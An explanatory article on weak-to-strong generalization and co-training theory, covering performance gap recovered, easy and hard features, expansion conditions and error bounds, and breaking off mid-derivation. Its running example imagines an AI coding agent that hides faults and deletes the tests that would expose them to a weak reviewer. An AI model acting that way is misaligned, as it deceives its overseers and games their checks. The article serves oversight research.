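# When weak supervision on easy features can teach correct behavior on hard ones

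## What does it mean to teach hard cases through easy features?

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model learns a task from a less capable supervisor's labels and ends up doing the task better than the supervisor. The supervisor can be a person, a smaller model, or a few hand-written rules. The idea grew out of weak supervision, an older branch of the field in which engineers train models on cheap, partly wrong labels because good ones cost too much. AI safety researchers are concerned with tasks where nobody can supply good labels because the work is too complicated for its overseers to judge.

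One account of how a student can outperform its supervisor relies on features, the properties of a case that help predict its correct label. The supervisor can use only easy features, while the student can also use hard ones. When a case has both kinds, the supervisor labels it correctly using the easy features, and the student can learn from that label how to use the hard ones. The student may then correctly label a case that has only hard features, which the supervisor can't use.

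### Why the supervisor may be the weaker party

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behavior more common. This works when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer can't reliably tell whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so the ratings are no longer a reliable measure of good behavior.

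The difficulty is worse for tasks with no answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers handing safety research to AI agents, argues that human approval is no evidence of correctness on such tasks, and describes two ways forward. Developers can improve the supervision, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can check, an approach usually called scalable oversight. Or they can train the model on tasks that people can supervise and rely on it to generalize to the rest. The second option requires predicting how the model will generalize, since nobody can grade the result directly. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes having the weak supervisor critique the stronger model's work, arguing that this is less demanding than labeling or judging the whole task. Basic research on weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor's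 labels unchanged and studies what a stronger student learns from them.

Until late 2023, most work on the problem was either theoretical or involved people supervising models whose output they could still evaluate. In December of that year, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI posed the question as an experiment that needs only two models, with a weak model replacing the weak human supervisor.

### The training setup

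The experiment has four steps.

1. Train a small pretrained model further on correct labels for some task. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label a fresh set of cases. Its answers are the weak labels, and any of them may be wrong. (Some papers call them pseudolabels.)
3. Train a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. For comparison, train another copy of the large model on the correct labels. Its score serves as a ceiling.

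The experimenters then score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against the true labels of a separate test set. Burns and colleagues summarized the outcome in one number, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%, the PGR is one half. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of one means the weak labels worked as well as true labels would have. The students nearly always had a PGR above zero, but how far above varied widely by task.

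Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its weak supervisor because the labels don't have to teach it a new skill. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only need to get the model to use that representation.

The experimenter has the true labels, but nobody would have them in the situation the experiment imitates. The experiment may also be easier than that situation. Burns and colleagues pointed out that large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future student could find it easy to imitate a human supervisor, while their own students had no such practice at imitating small models. The pretraining text also shows people doing many of the test tasks well, and knowledge that no human wrote down could be harder to draw out.

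Weak labels differ from randomly noisy ones because their errors are consistent. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) treats the supervisor as a fixed function of the case, so the supervisor repeats any mistake whenever the same case comes up. A student can therefore learn the pattern of mistakes along with the correct labels.

Their supervisor may also abstain. In one of their examples, the task is to classify documents as positive or negative, and the supervisor has two rules: a document containing "incredible" is positive, and one containing "horrible" is negative. All other documents get no label. The supervisor's coverage is the share of cases it labels. A student can improve on these rules by correcting the label when one of the words is misleading, and by labeling the documents that neither rule covers.

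### Features, and an agent that writes code

Suppose an AI agent submits changes to a company's software. A supervisor, perhaps a busy engineer or a small model, reads each change and labels it harmful or harmless. The supervisor can spot a visible sign of trouble, such as a deleted test (a small program that checks whether the software still works), but can't follow the logic of the change well enough to notice a hidden fault. The student is a stronger model that learns from these labels. It can represent whether a change hides a fault, though it may or may not learn to use that information.

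The deleted test is an easy feature because both the supervisor and the student can use it to predict the true label. The hidden fault is a hard feature because only the student can use it to predict the true label. An easy feature is a checkable sign if it reveals dangerous behavior to the supervisor, as the deleted test does.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) represent each case as a pair, with easy features in one part and hard features in the other. They assume that the supervisor's answer depends only on the easy features. We can then group cases by which kinds of features they contain.

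| Kind of case | The agent's change | True label | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | Deletes a test the software needs; no hidden fault | Harmful | Harmful |
| Hard-only | Leaves the tests alone; hides a fault they don't catch | Harmful | Harmless |
| Both-feature | Hides a fault and deletes the test that would have caught it | Harmful | Harmful |
| Neither | Ordinary, sound work | Harmless | Harmless |

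The table leaves out mistakes that a real reviewer would sometimes make, such as rejecting a good change because it removes an obsolete test. Shin and colleagues allow for such mistakes and assume only that the supervisor errs far less often on cases with an easy feature than on cases without one.

In their account, the model being trained learns to recognize hidden faults from cases that have both easy and hard features. The supervisor labels these cases correctly because of the easy feature, so the model can learn to link the hidden fault to the correct label. When a case has only hard features, the supervisor's label is too unreliable to learn from. The overlap density is the share of training cases that have both kinds of feature.

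Proofs about when this works use the terms "view" and "conditional independence". A view is one of two sets of features that describe the same case, each enough to predict its label. The term comes from Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), in which two classifiers label examples for each other. The two views of a web page were the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. Two views are conditionally independent if, once you know the true label, knowing one view doesn't help you predict the other.

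The code example meets neither definition. Deleted tests aren't a view, because many harmful changes delete no tests. An agent might also delete a test because the test would expose the fault, so even among harmful changes, the deletion is evidence about what else the change contains.

Lang and colleagues use a condition called expansion, which requires every sizeable set of cases to have enough neighbors in another specified set. Neighbors might be paraphrases of the same text, or cases that lie close together in a model's internal representation. For the agent's code, expansion would mean, roughly, that any sizeable group of wrongly approved changes has enough neighbors among the changes the supervisor labeled correctly.

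### Two rules the student might learn

The company wants the student to learn the rule "is the change harmful?" But it trains the student on the supervisor's labels, and the rule "would the supervisor object?" fits those labels at least as well. The two rules agree wherever the supervisor is right. In the table, they differ only on hard-only changes, the ones the company needed help with.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same ambiguity with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what is really happening, including whether someone has tampered with the camera. They can train it only on scenarios simple enough for them to know the answers. One possible reporter, which they call the direct translator, translates the AI's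 model of the world into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. If the people answer every training question correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training, so training on those answers can't favor one over the other.

If the people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better in training because it reproduces them. This is the usual situation in weak-to-strong training. Every hard-only change in the training set is labeled "harmless", so a student that applies the intended rule is penalized for disagreeing. Burns and colleagues noted that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

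When a student outperforms its supervisor, something other than fitting the labels must have pushed it toward the intended rule. Training may have stopped before the student learned the supervisor's mistakes, or those mistakes may be hard for the student to reproduce. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, which builds on the second possibility, the student outperforms its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

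Both-feature cases alone don't determine what a student learns, because it can account for all of their labels by looking at the deleted test and ignoring the fault. But they are the only cases in the table that provide any correctly labeled evidence about hidden faults.

### How this differs from easy-to-hard generalization

A related line of research studies easy-to-hard generalization, which has a similar name to weak-to-strong training but uses correct labels that cover only easy cases. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as performance on hard test questions after training only on easy ones, with difficulty set by a human measure such as school grade. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two settings by which labels the overseer provides. In its setting, the overseer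 gives reliable labels on easy tasks and none on hard ones, whereas in weak-to-strong training the overseer also labels the hard tasks, but unreliably.

The word "hard" also changes meaning. Hase and colleagues use it to describe a whole question, such as one from a college course. In the feature account, it describes a property that the supervisor can't use, and the same case may have an easy feature too.

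An easy-to-hard version of the code example would train the student on small changes that engineers had checked line by line, then use it on large ones. None of the training labels would reward the student for copying an engineer's blind spot, but the two rules would still fit those labels equally well. The vault example is also an easy-to-hard problem, at least as long as people label the simple scenarios correctly.

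Hase and colleagues compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, testing both on hard questions. On four question-answering datasets, using open models of up to 70 billion parameters, training on easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions gave over no training. Sun and colleagues used easy competition mathematics problems to train an evaluator, a model that scores solutions. The evaluator still helped pick out good solutions to problems harder than any it had trained on, which fits their premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

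Other results are less encouraging. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted six benchmarks into ten bands of difficulty and found that models generalized markedly less well as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the training data was easier or harder than the test data.

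Some of the disagreement may come from how difficulty is measured. *Revisiting* estimates it from models' performance, while Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, and a gap of several school grades could be fairly small for a language model. Hase and colleagues also warned that their result might weaken if the gap were large enough.

If a supervisor abstained on exactly the cases it would get wrong, only correct labels would remain, and a weak-to-strong problem would become an easy-to-hard one. The code reviewer can't do this. It can't tell a change that hides a fault without deleting any tests from sound work, so it has no reason to abstain.

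## Why can one view of an example train a classifier on another?

A supervisor that can't tell which of its labels are wrong can still train an accurate student, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the features the student uses. Blum and Mitchell proved a result of this kind in 1998, though they were trying to reduce hand labeling rather than solve an oversight problem. People label web pages reliably but slowly, while a program can collect millions of unlabeled pages, so they wanted to train a classifier from a few labeled pages and many unlabeled ones.

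### Two views and the co-training loop

Each case is a pair (x1, x2), with one part for each view. Either view is sufficient to predict the label, so each has a correct rule, and the two rules must agree on every case that can occur. Unlabeled cases are therefore informative, because if a candidate rule for x1 and a candidate rule for x2 disagree on an unlabeled case, they can't both be correct.

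Agreement also lets labels spread from one page to another. Two pages with identical text must have the same label, and so must any page whose incoming links use the same wording as the links to either one. If enough pages are connected in this way, one true label determines the label of every page in the group.

Exact matches are rare, so the practical algorithm, co-training, trains two classifiers that generalize. For example, a link that reads "my advisor" probably points to a faculty member's page. A classifier that has learned this from link text can label the pages such links point to. A second classifier, trained on the text of those pages, can then learn that "research interests" is also a sign of a faculty page.

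1. Train one classifier on the page text of the labeled pages and another on their link text.
2. Have each classifier look through a small random pool of unlabeled pages and label the few it is most confident about.
3. Add those pages to the labeled set, refill the pool, and return to step 1.

A new label helps only when the classifier that supplied it is right about a page the other would have gotten wrong. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, proved that the loop can reduce errors if the two initial classifiers disagree often enough relative to their error rates. They also proved that the improvement levels off after some number of rounds, as experimenters had often observed.

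### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tested the loop on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to recognize course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. In each of five random splits, they set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the algorithm true labels for 12 others, three of them course pages. The remaining 776 were unlabeled.

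Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. In every round, each classifier labeled one page as a course page and three as something else, so 30 rounds added up to 240 labels that no person had checked. Blum and Mitchell also scored a combined classifier, which multiplied the probabilities from the other two. These are the average error rates on the test pages:

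| Training | Page text | Link text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would give a 22% error rate. Co-training roughly halved the errors of the page-text and combined classifiers but barely helped the link-text classifier, perhaps because links contain few words. The page-text classifier ended with about half the error rate of the link-text classifier that had supplied many of its labels, which makes it a small early example of a student outperforming its supervisor.

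Blum and Mitchell cautioned that they had tried only one dataset and one target. The experiment also doesn't directly test their theorem, which concerns a different procedure. In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) saw no apparent relationship between the theorem and the loop used in the experiment.

### The theorem and its core step

The theorem concerns a predictor that uses view 1 and a student that uses view 2. Besides sufficient views, it has three assumptions:

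- The views are conditionally independent given the true label.
- The predictor on view 1 is "weakly useful", which means roughly that it does somewhat better than chance.
- The correct rule on view 2 belongs to a class that some algorithm can learn efficiently even when random errors corrupt the training labels.

Under these assumptions, the student can reach any desired accuracy from unlabeled cases alone, with the predictor supplying all the labels.

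We can treat the predictor as a supervisor that flags some cases as positive. Let a be the share of truly positive cases it flags, and b the share of truly negative cases it flags. For now, we assume the student's only input is x2, although a real student usually gets the supervisor's features too.

Consider all the cases that share one particular value of x2. They all have the same true label, because view 2 is sufficient. The supervisor flags some of them and not others, depending on x1. But once we know the true label, x2 tells us nothing more about x1, so it tells us nothing more about whether the supervisor will flag the case. Therefore:

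P(flag | x2) = a if the true label is positive, and b if it is negative.

The chance of a flag is a for every positive case and b for every negative one, so a student that learns to predict this chance will, with enough data, output those two values. If a is greater than b, the student ranks every positive case above every negative case.

The supervisor is still a fixed function that repeats its mistakes, but the pattern in those mistakes depends only on x1. For a student trained only on x2, the mistakes look like random noise and average out.

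This argument makes no assumption about the supervisor's accuracy. In the lecture *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Blum (2018) gives the example of a supervisor that flags any page containing the word "syllabus", which appears on a third of course pages and a sixth of other pages. If 22% of pages were course pages, as in the experiment, this supervisor would be wrong about 28% of the time, more often than one that never flagged anything. Its flags would still contain enough information to train a perfect student, because it flags course pages at a higher rate than other pages.

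A poor supervisor slows learning. When the flag rates a and b are close, the student needs many cases to tell them apart, and the running time in Blum and Mitchell's proof grows as a polynomial in 1/(a − b).

### From a perfect ranking to correct labels

The student still has to turn its ranking into yes-or-no answers. Suppose that half of all cases are positive, and that the supervisor flags 70% of positive cases (a = 0.7) and 10% of negative ones (b = 0.1). It then mislabels 30% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, or 20% of cases overall. A student that minimizes its disagreement with the supervisor's labels will answer "positive" wherever a flag is more likely than not. This is true for positive cases but not for negative ones, so the ideal student answers every case correctly, including the 20% that the supervisor gets wrong.

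Now suppose that a = 0.3 and b = 0.01, again with balanced classes. This supervisor rarely flags a negative case but misses most positive ones, so its error rate is 35.5%. Both flag rates are below one half, so a student that minimizes plain error answers "negative" everywhere and is wrong on half of all cases, which is worse than its supervisor. More data won't help, because "always negative" disagrees with the weak labels on only 15.5% of cases, while the correct rule disagrees with them on 35.5%.

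This student still ranks every positive case above every negative one. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.3 would separate the two groups, so the failure comes entirely from using one half as the threshold.

Rebalancing fixes this by weighting the training cases so that flagged and unflagged ones have equal total weight. The student then answers "positive" wherever the flag rate for that x2 is higher than the overall flag rate. The overall rate, 0.155 in this example, is a weighted average of a and b, so it always falls between them. The developer doesn't need to know a, b, or how common positive cases are.

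Blum and Mitchell use the same idea to choose among candidate rules h. Instead of counting disagreements with the weak labels, they minimize

E(h) = P(h says positive | no flag) + P(h says negative | flag).

They show that E(h) increases linearly with the same measure of error computed against the true labels, as long as a exceeds b. In the example, "always negative" scores 1 and the correct rule scores about 0.45, so choosing the lower score selects the correct rule. They also report that their web-page results were sensitive to the balance between positive and negative pages, which depends on how many of each a classifier may add per round of the loop.

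Later work on noisy labels reached the same conclusion without reference to views. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows that when labels are wrong at random, at a fixed rate for each class, the best ranking under the noisy labels is also the best under the true ones, but the right threshold changes. It credits Menon and colleagues with proving in 2015 that balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, is the only measure built from those two rates that developers can safely optimize on noisy labels whatever the noise rates and class sizes. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits the same work with a similar result for AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.

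We can now state what "weakly useful" means. For some small margin ε, Blum and Mitchell require that

1. the supervisor flags at least a share ε of all cases, and
2. a flagged case is more likely to be positive than an average case, by at least ε.

A supervisor that never flags anything fails the first requirement, even if it is accurate because positives are rare. Together, the two requirements guarantee that a exceeds b by at least 4ε². Blum's lecture instead defines the term as a exceeding b by some margin.

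### When the views are imperfect

The argument can still hold when x2 isn't sufficient to determine the label. Suppose that, given x2, the label is positive with probability r. If the views are still conditionally independent, the flag rate is b + (a − b)r, which rises with r, so the student ranks cases as well as is possible from view 2 alone. Blanchard and colleagues extend the co-training result to cases like this.

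In the extended version of their paper, Blum and Mitchell also allow the correct rules for the two views to disagree on some cases. Suppose each rule calls half the cases positive and the two rules agree 90% of the time. A supervisor that flags 0.7 of the positives and 0.1 of the negatives under view 1's rule flags 0.64 and 0.16 under view 2's. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48, but the student can still learn from it.

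Lang and colleagues restate the original result as a bound on the student's true error. Among cases with a given true label, let α be the supervisor's error rate and w the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor. Then, if α is below one half:

student's true error ≤ (w − α) / (1 − 2α)

When the supervisor misses 30% of positive cases, a student that disagrees with it on 34% of positive cases is wrong on at most 10% of them. A student that sees only x2 must disagree with the supervisor on at least 30% of positive cases, because it gives the same answer to every case with the same x2. If it copies one of the supervisor's mistakes, it also contradicts the supervisor on all the cases with that x2 that the supervisor labeled correctly, which outnumber the mistakes.

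The same bound holds for cases where the supervisor abstained. It doesn't cover the supervisor that misses 70% of positives, whose student needs rebalancing.

### Why agreement is evidence of correctness

Calculating α or w requires some true labels, because both describe cases grouped by their true label. Dasgupta and colleagues give a bound that uses only unlabeled cases and the answers of two rules, the supervisor's rule and the student's rule. Each rule uses only its own view and may abstain.

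For each label i, take the cases that the supervisor labels i and on which the student gives an answer. Let dᵢ be the share of these on which the student gives a different label. Then, with high probability, the following holds for every label at once:

student's error on cases of true label i ≤ (dᵢ + εᵢ) / (1 − 2dᵢ − 2εᵢ)

The error rate is measured only on cases the student answers. The term εᵢ allows for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabeled cases grows and is larger for more complicated rules. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive for every label. When there is enough data to make εᵢ negligible, the bound guarantees an error rate below 6% at 5% disagreement and at most 33% at 20% disagreement. The guarantee disappears as disagreement approaches one half.

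Agreement is informative here because the two rules are related only through the true label. Suppose each rule is wrong on 10% of the cases in each of two classes. Since the views are conditionally independent given that label, both rules are wrong on only 1% of cases, and they disagree on 18%.

More generally, if the rules have error rates e₁ and e₂ within a class, they disagree on a fraction e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁) of its examples. When both error rates are below one half, this fraction is at least as large as either one, so if two such rules rarely disagree, both are rarely wrong. The reasoning fails if the rules share a source of error. For example, two reviewers who learned the same mistake from the same manual will agree and both be wrong.

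Two rules can also agree perfectly without being right, even on independent views. If both always answer "negative", they never disagree, which is why Dasgupta and colleagues require agreement on each label separately. If both have the labels reversed, unlabeled data can't reveal the error. The theorem therefore guarantees correctness only up to a renaming of the labels, and a few true labels are needed to identify the correct naming. Blum notes that one true label is enough in some cases, such as when the rules separate the classes with a flat boundary.

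The bound can also be very loose when the supervisor is poor. In the example with flag rates of 0.7 and 0.1, the ideal student is never wrong, but it disagrees with the supervisor on 12.5% of flagged cases and 25% of unflagged ones. The bound therefore guarantees only that its error is at most 17% on positive cases and 50% on negative ones. Low disagreement is good evidence that a student is right, but a student that often disagrees with a poor supervisor may be right too.

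### How much the independence assumption demands

Conditional independence requires the true label to account for all the statistical dependence between the two views. Web pages don't meet this condition. Among course pages, a link that reads "Introduction to Databases" makes it more likely that the page mentions SQL, a database language, because both views also depend on the subject of the course.

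Blum and Mitchell point out in a footnote that if the views are conditionally independent, only four pairs of rules can agree on every case: the correct pair, the same pair with its labels reversed, and the two pairs that give every case the same answer. Independence would therefore require the true label to be the only distinction that someone could draw reliably from either view. Blum and Mitchell had called independence somewhat plausible, since different people write a page and the links to it, but they concluded from their theorem that it isn't really so plausible.

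Dasgupta and colleagues call the independence assumption "rather strong" and at best approximately true in practice, though they say many successful applications rely on it. They suggest it could hold exactly in a simple statistical model of grammar, where a phrase and the words around it are independent once we know the phrase's grammatical category. Wang and Zhou say that even finding two sufficient views is hard in real applications. They also describe later proofs that replace independence with weaker conditions, including expansion.

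Without independence, the supervisor's flag rate can vary among cases with the same true label, and a student that sees only view 2 may learn that variation. Suppose the supervisor flags 5% of negatives. Positives come in two equally common kinds that look different in view 2, and the supervisor flags 60% of the obvious kind but only 2% of the subtle kind. On average it flags 31% of positives, far more than the 5% of negatives, so it still counts as weakly useful. But a student that learned every flag rate exactly would rank the subtle positives below the negatives, and no threshold would separate positives from negatives, even after rebalancing.

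## What can replace the assumption that the views are independent?

Blum and Mitchell's loop cut errors on web pages whose two views weren't independent, so a weaker condition must sometimes be enough. Their theorem also describes a single pass, while the loop takes many rounds. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) proposes a condition that accounts for both facts. A classifier on one view can reach the cases over many rounds, as long as the cases it is sure about keep leading to new ones.

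### How labels spread between two views

Their analysis covers only the positive cases, such as course pages. Each classifier either recognizes a page as positive or makes no prediction about it. Suppose that course pages fall into four groups by their text, P1 to P4, and into four groups by the links that point to them, L1 to L4. Suppose also that a classifier trained on some pages in a group recognizes the whole group.

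We can draw this as a graph, with a node for each group and a line between a text group and a link group when some pages belong to both. In this example, eight lines form a ring, and each line stands for one eighth of all course pages:

P1 – L2 – P2 – L3 – P3 – L4 – P4 – L1 – back to P1

In each round, every page that at least one classifier recognizes becomes a positive training example for both. If the text classifier starts out knowing only P1, the labels spread like this:

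| Round | Text groups known | Link groups known | Course pages that at least one classifier recognizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P1 | None | 2/8 |
| 1 | P1 | L1, L2 | 4/8 |
| 2 | P1, P2, P4 | L1, L2 | 6/8 |
| 3 | P1, P2, P4 | All four | 8/8 |

A fourth round adds P3 to the text classifier. If the views were independent, the graph would have all 16 possible lines. The pages in P1 would then include some from every link group, so the link classifier would learn all four groups in the first round.

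Now change two of the eight lines, so that P2 pairs with L1 instead of L3, and P4 pairs with L3 instead of L1. Every group still has two lines, but the graph has split into two rings:

P1 – L1 – P2 – L2 – back to P1

P3 – L3 – P4 – L4 – back to P3

Starting from P1, the loop learns L1 and L2 in the first round and P2 in the second, and then it has nothing left to learn from. The final classifier labels as negative any page it doesn't recognize, so it misses half of all course pages, however many unlabeled pages it has. A single labeled page from the other ring would let the loop reach the other half.

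### The expansion condition

Balcan, Blum and Yang's condition measures how far a graph is from splitting in this way. Choose any set of positive values in view 1 and any set in view 2, and suppose the classifiers recognize exactly those. The positive cases are ε-expanding if, for every such choice,

P(exactly one view recognized) ≥ ε × min[P(both recognized), P(neither recognized)]

All three probabilities are shares of the positive cases. The cases on the left are the useful ones, because the classifier that recognizes such a case can label it for the other.

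In the single ring, the hardest choice is four groups in a row, such as P1, L2, P2 and L3. Three lines then have both ends recognized, three have neither, and two have exactly one, so ε is 2/3. In the split graph, choosing all the groups in one ring leaves no line with exactly one end recognized, so ε is zero.

The name "expansion" comes from graph theory, where a graph expands if cutting it in two always crosses many lines relative to the number in the smaller part. Expansion doesn't require many lines per node. Balcan and colleagues note that a random graph with only three lines per node is very likely to expand.

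They prove that expansion is sufficient for the loop to succeed. If the initial classifiers recognize a share ρ of the cases, the loop reaches any target error δ after a number of rounds proportional to, at most,

(1/ε) × (1/ρ + log(1/δ))

The proof tracks the share of positive cases that both classifiers recognize. As long as these cases are no more common than those neither recognizes, expansion guarantees that the cases only one recognizes are at least ε times as common as those both recognize. Training both classifiers on the cases only one recognized increases the share both recognize by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2. Once that share passes one half, the remainder halves at least once every 8/ε rounds.

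Expansion allows the views to be strongly dependent. In one example, each view of a positive case is a list of d numbers, and the second list copies the first except for one randomly chosen entry, which takes a new random value. One view almost determines the other, yet the positive cases still expand, with ε on the order of 1/d. However, more rounds are needed, because a label can spread only a short distance in each one. Repeated rounds are unnecessary if the views are independent, or if they satisfy "weak dependence", a looser condition that Abney proposed in 2002.

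Balcan and colleagues also describe expansion as necessary "in some sense". If the loop reaches a pair of recognized sets that doesn't expand, it may never encounter a case where one classifier could help the other. But the definition covers every possible pair of sets, and the loop reaches only a few of them. The loop can therefore continue on a graph that fails the definition, provided the pairs that don't expand are rare and the loop is unlikely to reach them.

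### When confident labels are wrong

The theorem also requires that the classifiers never be "confident but wrong". Some learning methods satisfy this in simple settings. For instance, if the positive cases fill a rectangle, a learner can label as positive only the points inside the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples it has seen. That rectangle never extends past the true boundary. A weak supervisor can't offer this guarantee because its labels contain mistakes.

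Balcan and colleagues give a rough analysis of what happens when a share η of the lines joins a positive group to a negative one. Some negative cases then get labeled positive. Their number is small at first, but it grows exponentially, as the number of correct labels does, and it catches up once most positive cases are covered. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy rises until the share of positives correctly labeled and the share of negatives mislabeled add up to one, then falls.

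They simulated this on graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative groups in each view, three lines for each group in the first view, and noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Accuracy began to fall at roughly the predicted point. Running the loop too long can therefore reverse earlier gains in accuracy, even with very little noise.

Wei and colleagues took a step toward handling wrong labels in 2020. They studied self-training, in which a model learns from labels that an earlier model produced, and they used neighboring cases in place of the two views. As Lang and colleagues restate it, the theorem requires the neighborhood of any group of mislabeled cases to be at least c times as large as the group, with c above 3. The student must also fit the labels while giving neighbors the same answer. If neighbors always share a true label, the student's error is then at most 2/(c − 1) times the supervisor's,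 which is at most half when c is 5.

This theorem applies only when the supervisor makes mistakes on less than a third of each class, and each abstention counts as a mistake. So it can't cover a supervisor that labels only a small part of the data.

### Neighbors instead of views

Lang and colleagues give one bound for correcting wrong labels and another for extending to unlabeled cases. Wei and colleagues' bound would combine these two effects. Earlier bounds for weak supervision captured neither. For the supervisor that looks for "incredible" and "horrible", a bound from Fu and colleagues counts every unlabeled document as an error. On labeled documents, it allows an error rate of up to 4α(1 − α), which is 64% when the supervisor's error rate α is 20%.

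The new theory works on one true class at a time, such as all harmful changes, and divides it into correctly labeled, wrongly labeled and unlabeled cases. It also needs a rule for which cases are neighbors, such as treating paraphrases of the same text as neighbors. The rule can be any symmetric relation.

Let A and B be two of the three parts of a class. The class satisfies (c, q)-expansion from B to A if every group U that makes up more than a share q of B meets this condition:

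P(neighbor of U | A) > c × P(U | B)

With c = 0.8, a group that makes up half of B must have neighbors that make up more than 40% of A. Groups too small to matter are exempt, and q sets the cutoff. The condition applies only to groups that some possible student would single out, such as the cases in B that the student answers correctly. Many irregular groups therefore don't have to expand.

A student is robust at a case if it gives the same answer to that case and all its neighbors. Blum and Mitchell restricted the student to a single view, which excluded the features that caused the supervisor's mistakes. Lang and colleagues instead let the student use every feature, as long as its answers seldom change between neighbors.

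In the code example, a hard-only change might be a neighbor of a both-feature change with the same hidden fault. The correct label on the both-feature change helps only if the student treats the two changes alike, which it won't do if it has learned only to look for deleted tests.

### Correcting wrong labels

If the supervisor approves one harmful change by mistake but correctly rejects a neighboring harmful change, a robust student can't simply imitate it, because the student gives both changes the same answer and so can't match both labels. Approving both would be wrong and would contradict the correct label, while rejecting both would be right and would contradict only the mistaken label.

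We can turn this into a calculation for a task with two labels. As before, let α be the supervisor's error rate on a class and w the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor. Let b be the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects. The student makes an error either when it copies a mistake, which happens on a share α(1 − b) of cases, or when it contradicts a correct label, which happens on a share w − αb. Adding these gives

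student's true error = w + α(1 − 2b)

For a given amount of disagreement, the student is more accurate if more of that disagreement consists of corrections.

Expansion from the correctly labeled cases to the wrongly labeled ones puts a lower limit on b. When a robust student gets correctly labeled cases right, it also gets their neighbors right, and expansion ensures that many of those neighbors are cases the supervisor labeled wrongly. So b is at least c times the share of correctly labeled cases that the student gets right.

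Lang and colleagues' main correction bound follows from this argument. With ν as the share of labeled cases in the class at which the student isn't robust, it states that

student's true error ≤ w + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αν / (1 − 2α)

The bound requires that the exempted size q be less than ¾(1 − 2α) and that the student disagree with the supervisor or fail to be robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the labeled cases.

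Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.2, c is 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with 20% of the weak labels. The second condition allows up to 32%, so the bound applies:

0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.16

The student is wrong on at most 16% of the class, compared with 20% for the supervisor. Adding the two rates without using expansion would allow an error of up to 40%.

This version gives up some precision for simplicity. The tighter bound behind it is

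student's true error ≤ [w − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αν] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

For the same numbers, it gives 10%. If the supervisor rejects 800 of 1,000 harmful changes and wrongly approves the other 200, then in the worst case that expansion allows, the student gets 750 of the 800 right, or 93.75%. The student must then correct at least 0.8 × 93.75% = 75% of the supervisor's mistakes, or 150 changes. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor on 50 + 150 = 200 changes and is wrong on 50 + 50 = 100, or 10% of the total.

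A fully robust student must disagree with some of the weak labels. If it gets all 800 correctly labeled changes right, it must also correct at least 160 of the 200 mistakes, so it disagrees with at least 16% of the labels. If it disagrees with exactly 16%, its error is at most 4%. Closer agreement with the weak labels improves the guarantee for this student because robustness prevents it from reaching that agreement by simply copying them.

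Real classifiers are rarely robust on every case, since someone can usually find a small edit that changes the answer. Lang and colleagues therefore extend both of their bounds to students that are robust on average. If a student's answers on a case and a random neighbor differ 1% of the time on average, then at most 10% of cases can have more than a 10% chance of differing from a random neighbor. Counting those cases as non-robust raises the tighter bound in the example from 10% to 15%. The extension also requires a stricter form of expansion, in which a group's reach doesn't depend on a few unlikely neighbors.

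### Extending to unlabeled cases

The second bound covers cases where the supervisor abstained. It requires expansion from these unlabeled cases to both the correctly labeled and the wrongly labeled ones.

Let u be the share of unlabeled cases in the class that a fully robust student gets wrong. Those errors have neighbors among the correctly labeled cases, and the student gets the neighbors wrong too, so it contradicts their labels. The unlabeled cases it gets right have neighbors among the wrongly labeled cases. It gets those right, which also contradicts their labels. Expansion at rate c in both directions therefore gives

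w ≥ c[(1 − α)u + α(1 − u)]

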